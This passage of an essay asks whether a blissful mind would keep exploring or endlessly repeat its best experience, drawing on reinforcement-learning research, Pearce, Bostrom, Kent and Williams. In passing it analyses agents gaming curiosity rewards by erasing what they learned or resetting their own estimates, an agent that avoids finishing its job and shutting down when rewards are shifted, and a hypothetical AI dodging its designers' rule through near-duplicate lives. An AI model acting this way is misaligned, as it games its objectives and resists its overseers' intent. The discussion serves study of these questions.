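One objection is that information is often useful in ways nobody can foresee. Someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of soil out of curiosity might find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a mind could notice how often such digging has been worthwhile in the past and set aside effort for it. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but discoloured soil only when digging is easy. They also point out that human curiosity is sometimes poorly directed. People were long satisfied with the explanation that an angry Thor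 causes lightning, and students now find the correct explanation dull although it is much more useful.

Such a mind could still decide to become curious because curiosity is pleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a drug that delights you whenever you open a car door. You already open car doors when you need to get in, and on the drug you might stand there opening and closing one instead of driving to the shops.

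They apply the same reasoning to boredom. Suppose a superintelligence controls a billion galaxies, wants to eat cheesecake, and can only find out how good a cheesecake is by trying it. It might use up one galaxy over a million years without ever eating the same kind twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time, knowing that a human would be bored but not caring.

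With so much at stake, the search should be very thorough. Using up a second galaxy on it would be worthwhile if that improved the remaining cheesecake by more than about one part in a billion. The mind could therefore explore for longer than humans have existed and still devote almost all its resources to repetition. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the example works only if each cheesecake's value stays the same once the mind has learned it, and if the mind's preferences don't already include a penalty for boredom. They don't expect a real superintelligence to want only cheesecake.

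They think a superintelligence would most likely explore by calculation, but that language models might end up valuing exploration for its own sake, as humans did. They add that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient. That seems right if the AI wants the drive only for its results, but if it values discovery for its own sake, replacing the drive would look like a loss by its current goals.

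Calculating the exact value of information can also be impractical. Peterson and Verstynen (2019) describe the standard problem, in which both exploring and exploiting serve to maximise reward, as intractable. They propose treating it as a competition between collecting known rewards and building a better model of the world. A greedy rule, which always takes what looks best at the moment, solves this version, and they argue that it also maximises reward in the original problem. If they are right, a designer might have a practical reason to build a mind that wants knowledge for its own sake.

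### When information is worth nothing

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can't lower an agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, explain that the result holds if the agent's choice doesn't affect the facts it is uncertain about. This condition can fail when several agents interact, and then more information can do harm.

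Free information can't hurt under these conditions, but it is worth nothing if no possible answer would change what the agent does. A mind that is certain it has found its best experience is in this position, so Good's theorem gives it no reason to keep looking.

London and Mohseni extend the theorem to learning about one's own values. They describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange together. At first the two see only two options, dividing it or fighting over it, and they like both equally. On reflection, the arborist realises that she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises that he wants the rind. Dividing the orange so that each gets the part they want is therefore much better for both of them than they had thought.

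A single mind could improve a favourite experience in the same way. Suppose listening to music is worth 12 when the mind listens closely and 8 when it doesn't, and each happens half the time, so the average is 10. A mind that notices the difference can listen closely every time and get 12. It could therefore keep finding better versions of experiences it already knows, without trying anything unfamiliar. This kind of reflection usually takes time, though, and it stops helping when finer distinctions no longer change what the mind chooses.

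### Worlds that keep changing

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "continual reinforcement learning" for settings in which "the best agents never stop learning". Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, contrast such settings with checkers, which researchers have solved. A program that plays the solution can't improve its results by learning more.

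Behdin and colleagues argue that most real-world systems are in a different position. A recommendation system changes the tastes of the people it serves, and the world also changes for unrelated reasons. A system's owners may change what they want from it. It will also meet situations that its training never covered, because the world is far more complicated than any agent in it. Their examples include Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it on users' reactions about every two hours. By the company's own figures, it made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. An improvement like this doesn't show that the learning must go on forever.

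Change can keep exploration worthwhile if it isn't too fast. Using the earlier figures, suppose the world changes every 1,000 periods, and each time the mind loses its discovery worth 20 and goes back to an experience worth 10, with a fresh supply of untried ones. After each change it explores for about 100 periods and repeats its new discovery for about 900, so it spends roughly a tenth of its time exploring for as long as it lasts. But if the world changes every 50 periods, exploring is never worthwhile, because the mind can't use a discovery for long enough to make up for what it gave up to find it.

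Bliss might be more like checkers than like suggesting code, because if a mind runs its favourite experience as a simulation and its tastes stay fixed, the experience doesn't have to change when the outside world does. Something still has to look after the power supply and keep learning to deal with new dangers, but that could be a system separate from the mind having the experience, like the machines that work for Yudkowsky's aliens.

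### Worlds that never run out

Exploration could also go on forever if there were always something better to find. Suppose every untried experience has a 1% chance of being twice as good as the best one so far and is otherwise worth 0. The break-even point stays at 99 remaining periods, however good the best experience already is. A mind with a million periods would spend all but the last 99 trying new experiences, and about 99% of these would be worth nothing. An immortal mind that cared equally about all periods would never stop exploring to repeat the best experience it had found.

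That result is a reason to doubt that experiences could keep doubling in value. A mind of fixed size has a finite number of possible states, so at least one must be the best by its own standard. But the number of states can be enormous. Thirty cheesecake ingredients, each in one of a hundred possible amounts, give 10 to the 60th power recipes, far more than anyone could bake with the matter in a billion galaxies. The mind wouldn't have to bake them all, since two recipes that differ by a gram of sugar taste much the same. How long the search lasts depends largely on how well the mind can predict an experience without having it.

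Some critics expect mathematics to supply useful problems endlessly, because for certain kinds of problem no program can solve every case. Even a paperclip maximiser might need to keep solving them. A sceptical reply is that the hardest cases may never matter in practice, and that perfect play tends to be dull in games where people have come close to it. The video game Elden Ring offers hours of challenges, but expert players have finished it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through a few doors and twitching in place. Such games show that a hard problem can have a repetitive solution, though they may be a poor guide to the universe because they have fixed rules and a clear end.

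Research on idealised learning agents suggests that exploration might continue forever but become extremely rare. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. As it runs out of things to learn, the probability that it explores falls towards zero. To take a simple example, an agent that explores with probability 1/*n* in period *n* will explore about 14 times in its first million periods and only about 7 more times by its billionth, but it will never stop completely.

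Inq's design guarantees that it will eventually act optimally in any world a computer could simulate, as long as it discounts the future suitably. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that such a guarantee is dangerous because the agent must keep trying everything, including things that might destroy it. Eventually it will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because it would mean a great loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world. They propose a safer agent that leaves exploring to a mentor and relies on the mentor less and less.

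Their proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. If designers gave an agent such reward and built it to recognise this, it could stop exploring. A mind with permanent access to bliss might be in that situation. An ordinary utility maximiser isn't guaranteed to do well in every possible world, so it could stop even without such reward if it judged that the next try would probably lose more utility than it gained.

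## Can a mind be designed to be happy and still keep striving?

A mind that knows it has found its best experience has no reason to try anything else. A designer who wanted it to keep striving could make its happiness depend on doing better than it expected, so familiar successes would stop pleasing it. Or the designer could keep the mind blissful all the time, but slightly less so whenever something needed doing.

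### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness as its prediction error. They leave aside whether the agent feels anything. They also distinguish happiness from pleasure, which in their scheme is just the reward. Their formula is:

happiness = *r* + γV̂(after) − V̂(before)

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and V̂ is its estimate, made before and after the step, of the total reward still to come. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ.

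Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent expects a reward of 1 followed by a position worth 10. Its estimate beforehand is 1 + 9 = 10. It then receives a reward of 2 but finds that its new position is worth only 9. Its happiness is 2 + 8.1 − 10 = 0.1.

Daswani and Leike split this number into two parts. The "payout" is the reward minus the expected reward, which is 1 here. The "good news" is the change in what the agent expects from the future, which is −1 here, or −0.9 after discounting. In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just as she hears that the engines have failed. The payout is positive but the news is terrible, so she is unhappy. If she had boarded expecting a crash, the announcement would have changed little and she would have been happy about the drink.

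They prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. If a coin toss gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, an informed agent expects 0.5, so its happiness is 0.5 or −0.5 and averages zero. Without chance, its happiness is zero at every step. A mind that replays an experience worth 1 per step, and knows that it will do so forever, has plenty of pleasure, but by this definition its happiness is 1 + (0.9 × 10) − 10 = 0.

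The evidence that people work this way is weak. Daswani and Leike tested their formula on 17,658 people who had played a gambling game on their phones and reported how happy they felt. Its predictions correlated with the reports at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.59 for a model in which happiness is accumulated reward. They call the result inconclusive and acknowledge that their definition doesn't explain why some people have a higher baseline happiness than others.

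An agent could try to raise its own happiness by being pessimistic. Suppose each reward *r* lies between 0 and 1 and the agent fixes every estimate at −10. Its happiness at each step is *r* − 9 + 10, or *r* + 1, so it is happy even when it receives no reward. But it can no longer use its estimates to judge which actions are better, and Daswani and Leike conclude that it wouldn't act sensibly.

Pessimism can also make an agent less happy. In another of Daswani and Leike's examples, an agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0 per step, or accept a single reward of −1 to reach a place that yields 2 per step. A pessimist never moves. An optimist has one unhappy step and then many happy ones, until its expectations catch up. Daswani and Leike add that an agent that explicitly maximises its own happiness is no longer a reinforcement learner. They would rather take a learning method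 as given and ask which environment would make it happy.

### An agent that loses interest in winning

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, describes an agent that does pursue its own prediction errors. He wants to explain how an agent could choose its own goals. The agent picks a state as its goal and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in that state. If it picked goals by value alone, it would keep picking the nearest state it could reach. At the end of a rewarding maze, it would stay and relive the victory for as long as the game allowed.

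Gershman's agent instead picks the goal that promises the largest total of future prediction errors, with later errors counting for less. This total has a simple form. Each error adds the agent's estimate for the next state and subtracts its estimate for the present one. The estimate added at one step is therefore subtracted at the next, and all the estimates cancel except the first. The result is:

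U = V − V̂

V is the total future reward that pursuing the goal will really bring, and V̂ is the agent's estimate of that total. The cancellation works only if the estimates stay fixed, or nearly fixed, during the calculation.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the maze exit gives a reward of 1 per step forever, for a total discounted value of 10. A new goal three steps away gives the same reward once the agent gets there, so its value now is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The agent has an accurate estimate of the exit's value but estimates the new goal's value at only 5.

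| Option | True value (V) | Estimate (V̂) | V − V̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the exit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Go to the new goal | 7.29 | 5 | 2.29 |

A value maximiser stays, because 10 is more than 7.29. Gershman's agent leaves, because 2.29 is more than 0.

He also describes a mixed agent, which gives value a weight of α and expected prediction error a weight of 1 − α. Staying then scores 10α and leaving scores 2.29 + 5α, so the agent leaves if α is below 2.29/5, or about 0.46.

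Gershman finds similar behaviour in children's play. In one experiment, adults told four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, and most took one within easy reach. When the adults suggested making a game of it, the children preferred pencils they had to jump for. Gershman thinks they chose a goal that would teach them about their own abilities, though they may simply have enjoyed jumping.

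The agent leaves the exit only because it underestimates the new goal. If it estimated that goal at 9, leaving would score −1.71 and it would stay. It also has to foresee that it will be pleasantly surprised, which is odd, because an agent that could work out the true value of 7.29 would have no reason to estimate 5. It might, though, learn from experience that some kinds of goals usually turn out better than it expects. Gershman offers no simulations and says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm.

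He expects such an agent to keep choosing new goals and never stop learning, but that requires an endless supply of goals that it underestimates. Once all its estimates are accurate, every goal scores zero and the pure version has no reason to prefer one over another. As Gershman notes, the mixed version goes back to choosing by value, so it would settle at the best exit it had found.

### Can the agent deceive itself?

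Gershman claims that this design is hard to game by self-deception. If the agent made everything rewarding, it would soon come to expect those rewards and its prediction errors would fall to zero.

This works for the pure version but not for the mixed one. Suppose the mixed agent can raise the reward at the exit from 1 to 1,000 per step, so that staying is worth 10,000. With a weight of only 0.01 on value, staying scores 100 and the new goal scores 2.34. Even a small weight on value could therefore make the agent stay if it can raise the reward enough. Gershman suggests that people may differ in this weight, which may make some more prone to self-deception.

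The agent could also keep itself surprised by learning slowly. Gershman replies that this would reduce the value it obtains. That is true while it still has something useful to learn, but at the exit it already collects the full reward. If it reset its estimate for the exit to 0 after every step, the same reward would be a pleasant surprise each time, and staying would score 10 − 0 = 10, well above 2.29. This is the pessimism that Daswani and Leike describe, applied where it doesn't worsen the agent's choices.

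If the agent plans using its present estimate of 10, resetting the estimate gains it nothing, because staying still scores 0 by the present estimate. An agent that predicts how surprised it will feel later does have a reason to reset. Gershman's claim therefore seems right only for an agent that puts no weight on value and either judges its plans by its present estimates or can't alter them.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

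Other designs base an agent's reward on its errors in predicting what it will observe. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes two versions that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. In one, the reward is the size of the error. In the other, it is how much the error falls after the agent has learned from the observation, which researchers call learning progress.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error and rewarding it for progress in reducing that error lead to different behaviour when part of the world is random. Suppose an agent can watch a television showing only static or look at an unfamiliar picture. Its error on the static is 7 both before and after learning, while its error on the picture falls from 4 to 3. An agent rewarded for error gets 7 from the static and 4 from the picture, so it watches the static forever. An agent rewarded for progress gets 0 from the static and 1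 from the picture, so it studies the picture until it has nothing more to learn from it.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and let agents change the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently. One remedy is to count only prediction errors about things the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent has a remote control, because the agent can then produce the noise itself.

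Bhaskara and Wang compared several kinds of curiosity on a grid of 900 squares. Half the squares each had a fixed pattern of pixels, and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent could predict the fixed patterns. The agent rewarded for prediction error had an average error of 7.11, about what it would get by guessing. The agent rewarded for one-step progress had an error of 2.94, slightly worse than the 2.35 of an agent that wandered at random, which works well on a grid without walls. Bhaskara and Wang's method estimates the lowest error the agent could reach on a square and rewards only the error above that. With this method, the error was 1.86.

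Learning progress did better in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025). In a simulated driving task, the learning-progress agent visited 77% of the possible combinations of position and speed, and 67% when one of its actions could produce random observations. An agent that used the remedy based on what it could affect fell from 91% to 13%. Learning progress was much more robust to noise, but several rival methods explored more when there was no noise. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the reward for progress faded as the agent ran out of new places and rose sharply when it found an unseen area.

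An agent that seeks learning progress would tire of an exact repeat because it has nothing more to learn from it, which is close to the boredom a designer might want. But *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) calls learning progress an abstract target that every measure only approximates, and an agent might exploit the difference between the measure and the target. If it could erase what it had learned about its favourite picture, it could relearn the picture repeatedly and earn the reward each time. Neither of the 1991 formulas includes a penalty for forgetting.

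Curiosity of this kind also doesn't make a mind happy. Gershman points out that an agent drawn to errors may spend much of its time in unpleasant states, because bad surprises attract it as much as good ones. Researchers still build on the idea. The robotics paper *Learning to See through Action* (2026) bases a robot's curiosity on the errors of its vision model and its model of the world. Such errors may well lead a robot to explore usefully, whether or not it enjoys anything.

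### Pearce's gradients of bliss

David Pearce proposes raising the whole range of feeling, so that the worst moments of a future life are better than the best moments of a present one, while keeping the differences in feeling that guide action.

*Life in the Far North*, an essay from Pearce's organisation BLTC Research, defends this view against the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Gilbert compares emotion to a compass and warns that a compass "perpetually stuck on north is worthless". The essay replies that our sensitivity to differences guides us, wherever we are on the scale between pain and pleasure. It cites people with hyperthymia, whose mood is unusually high nearly all the time. They still have better and worse days, and some activities still make them happier than others. David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published posthumously in 1779, contains the same idea,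 that a drop in pleasure could prompt a hungry animal to eat just as pain does.

Reinforcement learning offers some support for the idea that a mind can be designed to be happy and still keep striving. As Daswani and Leike note, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which actions are best. If eating when hungry is worth 3 and skipping the meal is worth −5, adding 100 to each makes them 103 and 95, so eating is still better by 8.

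The argument assumes that the rewards never stop. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it finishes a job and shuts down will hurry. If its designer adds 100 points to every step, it gains 99 points per step while it works, so it scores higher by not finishing.

Raising every reward can also mislead an agent that is still learning. An agent that starts out expecting no reward may be satisfied with whatever it finds first, as the low-aspiration agents in Dubey and colleagues' grid were satisfied with empty squares. To prevent this, the designer also has to raise the agent's starting expectations. If the reward at each step rises by 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, every starting estimate has to rise by 1,000.

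Once the agent expects the extra reward, it is no happier by Daswani and Leike's definition, because 100 + 0.9 × 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. Its pleasure, in their sense, is still 100 higher at every step. So whether Pearce's proposal would make anyone happier depends on whether feeling good comes from the amount of reward or from how far the reward exceeds expectations. Hyperthymic people seem to stay happier than others even though they have had plenty of time to get used to their lives, which counts in Pearce's favour.

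### Objections to Pearce

The psychologist Brock Bastian criticises Pearce's project on several grounds. In *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), he argues that people adapt to pleasures, so a lifetime in a luxury resort would eventually stop being enjoyable. Pearce agrees about the resort. In *The End of Suffering*, published in Philosophy Now, he says that no improvement in our surroundings can permanently change the brain's default level of well-being, which is why he wants to change the brain.

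Bastian also argues that we feel pleasure only by contrast with something worse, as when someone gets into a hot spa after a freezing pool. Pearce's design keeps contrasts, but it assumes a low point can feel wonderful despite being worse than what came before. If feelings depended entirely on contrast, a low point on the raised scale would feel as bad as a low point does now.

A third objection comes from an experiment in which 167 students took either paracetamol or a placebo and rated 40 pictures. The paracetamol group reacted less strongly to both unpleasant and pleasant pictures, though their judgements of how blue the pictures were didn't change. Bastian infers that reducing pain is just as likely to reduce pleasure. One drug can't show that this holds for every change to the brain, and a designer of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy the link between pain and pleasure.

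The experiment does point to a practical difficulty for humans. If a brain's scale runs from 0 to 100 and can't go higher, raising the floor to 90 leaves only a tenth of the range to guide action. If differences below 1 are too small to notice, the brain would have about ten distinguishable levels instead of a hundred. Pearce's proposal therefore also requires raising the ceiling, and nobody knows how far that is possible in a human brain.

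Lastly, Bastian argues that pursuing happiness tends to make people less happy, because they become disappointed when they keep checking whether they are happy yet. This seems less of a problem for Pearce, since people who were already happy could pursue other things.

Another worry is that a blissful species would get stuck in a state that is good but far from the best. HedWeb's *Objections* answers that increasing dopamine activity would strengthen motivation and make a wider range of activities rewarding. This is a better argument that people would keep striving than that they would be blissful. Berridge's experiments separated wanting from liking, and dopamine seems to matter mainly for wanting. More of it could make people strive constantly without enjoying much.

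Some of Pearce's critics ask instead why there should be any dips at all. A mind that moves between 90 and 110 averages perhaps 100, so holding it at 110 would give it more pleasure. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) accepts that classical utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness, seems to favour turning all available matter into "utilitronium", a uniform substance optimised for bliss. But he thinks uniform pleasure is incompatible with intelligence, which depends on responding differently to good and bad events. He argues that, for the foreseeable future, even strict utilitarians should aim for gradients. As a compromise, he suggests keeping an island of intelligent minds with gradients and converting the rest of the reachable universe into utilitronium.

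BLTC also conjectures that the dips might one day become unnecessary, if machines and implants took over detecting what is wrong. The mind could then stay at its highest level permanently, but it would have left the striving to the machines.

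## Is an exact repeat of a blissful state worth having?

Suppose a mind's best hour is spent hearing a certain symphony for the first time. As often as it likes, it can restore its state from before the first note and hear the symphony for the first time again. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whether the second hour adds anything to the first.

### What an exact repeat requires

In an exact repeat of hearing the symphony, the mind's state matches the original, so it includes no memory of the first hearing. Listening again in the ordinary way is only a similar experience, because the mind now knows how the symphony ends. Remembering the first hearing isn't an exact repeat either, because the memory is a new experience about an old one.

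An exact repeat also requires the mind's surroundings to match. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) describes a scanner that makes a perfect copy of a man called Bob. If one Bob then sees a 0 in an experiment and the other sees a 1, their moods and later behaviour will probably differ slightly. So the mind needs the same inputs at the same moments, and the same random numbers if its program uses any. This is easy to arrange for a program on an isolated digital computer but may be impossible for a human brain. The physicist Adrian Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, notes that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state and that human identity might be impossible to copy for the same reason.

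The mind also can't count its runs, because keeping a count would make each run different. For it to have exactly 1,000 runs, something outside the repeated state has to count them.

Playing back a recording of a brain's activity differs from running the brain again. A contributor to *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, a forum discussion, imagines logging every change in every neuron while a brain has an experience. Resetting the brain and giving it the same input should produce the same experience. But someone could also build a second brain whose neurons ignore their inputs and follow the log. Its activity would have the same pattern, though no neuron would be responding to any other.

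In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) gives a reason to doubt that such a playback would feel like anything. He considers a computer whose parts break down but by luck still produce the right outputs, and judges that it only mimics the program it is supposed to run. The neurons in the second brain follow a log rather than firing correctly by luck, but they are just as unresponsive as the broken parts.

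### One hour of bliss or a thousand?

Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first view "Duplication" and the second "Unification". Running a blissful hour 1,000 times produces 1,000 hours of bliss if Duplication is true, but only one hour, with 1,000 physical causes, if Unification is true. Unification also implies that Yudkowsky's universe of one endlessly repeated moment would contain that moment only once. Bostrom mostly discusses brains that exist at the same time, but he also mentions brains that existed millions of years ago, so his arguments apply to one computer that runs the same hour repeatedly.

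He defends Duplication partly because of what Unification would imply about pain. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in agony. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so we can't object to making it on the ground that it would. Most people would find this hard to accept, perhaps partly because they know that real copies would soon diverge and suffer in different ways. But the objection to making the copy still seems strong if we set that aside.

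Bostrom also argues against Unification from the size of the universe. Astronomical evidence suggests that the universe may well be infinite, in which case chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification is true, every possible human experience would then exist whatever anyone does, and nobody could add to the world's pain or pleasure. By the same reasoning, a human-like mind would gain nothing by running its blissful hour even once. Bostrom thinks we should reject any view that makes our actions so pointless. Duplication doesn't clearly avoid the problem, though, because if infinitely many copies of the hour already exist, adding one more leaves the number infinite.

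Bostrom also argues that Unification, the view that identical experiences count as one, would undermine evidence from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some deluded observers will read 3.1 degrees instead. We normally assume that we are not among them, because such observers are rare. But under Unification, each precise experience of reading either value exists only once, so deluded readings are as common as correct ones and our own reading is no evidence of the true temperature. A supporter of Unification could answer that we should count observers instead of experiences. Bostrom expects any such repair to be less natural than accepting Duplication.

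He is less convincing when he appeals to intuition. If Unification were true, he writes, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. A supporter of Unification doesn't have to accept this, because two brains in the same state could both produce the one experience without either of them stopping.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of Unification that Bostrom found in print. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps one small part at a time until all the matter has changed places. If you are one of these brains, you never cross the table at any particular moment, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about persons and does not change the number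 of experiences, since at every stage there are two brains, each with its own stream of experience.

Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and sliding a thin insulator between the halves, so that two computers run the program that one ran before. He concludes that adding the insulator doubles the number of minds. A mind that wanted as much bliss as possible might therefore split its circuits into as many strands as could still carry a signal, which would be quicker than running the hour again. If the insulator leaks, Bostrom thinks there can be a fractional number of minds, such as 1.78, although nothing feels different from the inside. Kent thinks the same kind of splitting suggests there may be no sharp difference between running a program once and running it several times.

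The example of pain makes Duplication seem more likely than not, but none of these arguments comes close to settling the matter.

### Real but worthless repeats

A repeat might contain a separate experience and still not be worth having. Kent imagines that doctors scan the brain of Alice, a terminally ill 21-year-old, just before she dies. An isolated computer then runs the rest of her life in a simulated world. The programmers can run the same life *N* times, or scan *N* different people and run each life once. All the lives are equally good, and nobody outside will ever observe them.

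If each life has the value *V*, running Alice's life *N* times is worth *N* × *V*, the same as running the lives of *N* different people once each, and it takes fewer resources because it requires only one scan. Kent describes two intuitions against repeating Alice's life. Replication futility is the intuition that every run after the first adds nothing, and replication inferiority is the intuition that the extra runs add something, but less than the lives of different people would. He points out that someone can accept futility while believing that every run contains real and distinct experiences. Similarly, a forum commenter in *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life* thinks Bostrom is probably right about the number of experiences, but that there is no objective answer to whether you should want the extra ones.

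People enjoy an eleventh orange less than the first because they have already had ten, but Alice can't tire of her earlier runs because she doesn't remember them. Kent still finds it hard to shake the intuition that repeats are worth less. He might be happy to hear that he would get an extra year of life as an emulation, but his gratitude would be "at best muted" if he then heard that the same year would run again. He suggests that part of the intuition may be about fairness, since Alice gets *N* lives while other people get none. That concern doesn't apply to a mind deciding how to spend its own time.

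A rule that gives exact repeats no value would be easy to get around. The mind could change the shade of one pixel in each run so that no two runs were identical. Kent argues that such a tiny difference can't matter much, so if exact repeats are worth little, near-repeats must be worth little too. He imagines an AI whose job is to maximise the number of emulated lives. It finds the human life that needs the fewest resources to run and runs it everywhere. When its designers tell it that identical lives don't count separately, it switches to small variations on that life that also need few resources. The designers then have to specify how different lives must be to count separately, and Kent has no formula for that.

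### How the choice depends on the answer

Suppose a mind has enough power for 1,000 hours. It could repeat its best hour, which is worth 10, or have 1,000 different hours worth 7 each.

| How repeats count | Best hour, 1,000 times | 1,000 different hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every run counts in full | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Each run counts 1% less than the one before | About 1,000 | 7,000 |
| All the runs count as one | 10 | 7,000 |

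In the middle case, the mind should switch to the other hours after 36 runs. This would resemble dropping a favourite song that had gone stale, except that the mind would enjoy the 36th run exactly as much as the first.

The mind may not know which row is correct. If it considers just the top and bottom rows, it should choose the repeats only when it is at least 70% confident that every run counts in full. At 70%, the repeats have an expected value of (0.7 × 10,000) + (0.3 × 10) = 7,003.

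A standard reinforcement learner counts the reward from every run in full, so these doubts about repeats don't apply to it. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) compares such a learner to a hedonistic act utilitarian, who judges each action by how much pleasure it will bring. But the learner would repeat its best hour even if Unification were true, because its reward doesn't depend on how many experiences there are. Whether a repeat adds a second experience matters only to a mind whose utility function counts experiences, and its designers may have built in an answer without noticing.

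### Why a finite mind has to repeat itself

A mind can't avoid the question forever by never repeating anything, unless its memory keeps growing. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose the mind is closed, so that nothing reaches it from outside, and deterministic, so that each state leads to exactly one next state. After at most 2ⁿ steps, it must return to a state it has already been in, and it then repeats the same loop forever.

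A mind with three bits has eight states, numbered 0 to 7. Suppose it starts at 0 and goes to 3, then 5, then 1, then 3 again. From then on it can only repeat 3, 5, 1. It never returns to 0, so a mind doesn't have to relive its whole past, and its best state may not be part of the loop.

At a trillion steps per second, a memory of just 100 bits could go about 40 billion years without repeating a state, roughly three times the age of the universe, if its rule works through every state in turn. A rule picked at random would typically repeat a state in under half an hour, but with 1,000 bits even a random rule would typically take vastly longer than 40 billion years to do so. For a large mind, the argument therefore matters in practice only if the mind lasts forever.

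Random events or news from outside can break the fixed loop, but they can't prevent repetition. With infinite time and a finite number of states, at least one state must occur infinitely often, and so must at least one hour-long sequence of states. Kent makes the related point that if there is a limit to how different lives can be, in a suitable mathematical sense, then any large enough population must include two people with nearly identical lives.

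Keeping count of the repeats takes memory too. Ten bits are enough to count to about 1,000 and twenty to about a million, so a mind of fixed size must eventually lose count. If it is closed and deterministic, it ends up repeating itself exactly, with no memory of earlier rounds, whether or not it wanted to.

A closed, deterministic mind of fixed size must eventually repeat itself, which is a problem for people who think a repeating life has no value. A commenter on the forum post *Utopic Nightmares* regards existing in "a finitely repeating set of states" as morally equivalent to death, because the commenter values creativity for its own sake. By that standard, every such mind eventually dies, however creative it was at first. The commenter hopes that mathematics will supply new problems forever, but a mind with a fixed memory could work on only a finite number of them before it had to forget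 some and start again.

### If only pleasure counts

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. For them, a repeat is as good as the first experience, as long as it adds another pleasure. Notes for the podcast Mortality Matters make the more general claim that repetition can't use up the value of anything good in itself. An exact repeat of hearing a symphony gives the same pleasure the thousandth time, so if that pleasure was good once, it is good again.

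For hedonists, the value of an exact repeat therefore depends largely on the answer to Bostrom's question. If Unification is true, the second run contains no further pleasure, so they have no reason to want it. If Duplication is true, the second run contains as much pleasure as the first, so they can't agree with Kent that repeats add less.

Hedonists also have to decide how to measure a pleasure's length. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open problem whether an experience's duration should be the time on the clock or the time it seems to take. If a computer runs the blissful hour at 1,000 times normal speed, it finishes 1,000 runs in an hour. The mind feels 1,000 hours of bliss while only one hour passes on the clock, so even hedonists who accept Duplication might disagree about the total.

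### Would an immortal get bored?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character from a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir of life and been 42 for three centuries. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams thinks that everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. People need desires that give them a reason to go on living, such as a desire to finish a novel, which he calls categorical desires. Wanting food and shelter isn't enough, because someone might want these only if she has to be alive anyway. He thinks anyone with a settled character would eventually run out of categorical desires.

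Exact repetition prevents this kind of boredom. A mind starting its thousandth run doesn't remember hearing the symphony, so it is as eager as it was the first time. Williams considered a similar remedy, in which an immortal man is kept content at every moment by removing any awareness that would remind him of other times and interests. He didn't think this would make the man's life desirable. An exact repeat also can't fulfil a desire that reaches beyond the repeated stretch. A mind that wants to write a novel can't finish it by repeating the hour in which it starts chapter one.

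John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He separates self-exhausting pleasures, which people don't want again once they have had them, from repeatable ones, such as good food, music and sex. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove he can has no reason to climb it again, but he will still want good food. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises Fischer's argument as saying that repeatable pleasures could last forever if people spaced them out properly instead of repeating them "obsessively or mechanically". In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer compares this to rotating crops and says he could go back to physics refreshed after a walk, a film and a dinner with a friend.

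Fischer's reply supports a varied life much more than a loop. But people need to space out their pleasures because they tire of them, and a mind that restores its earlier state doesn't tire of them. Such a mind could repeat even a self-exhausting pleasure. For example, it could climb a mountain to prove itself every day if it forgot the earlier climbs.

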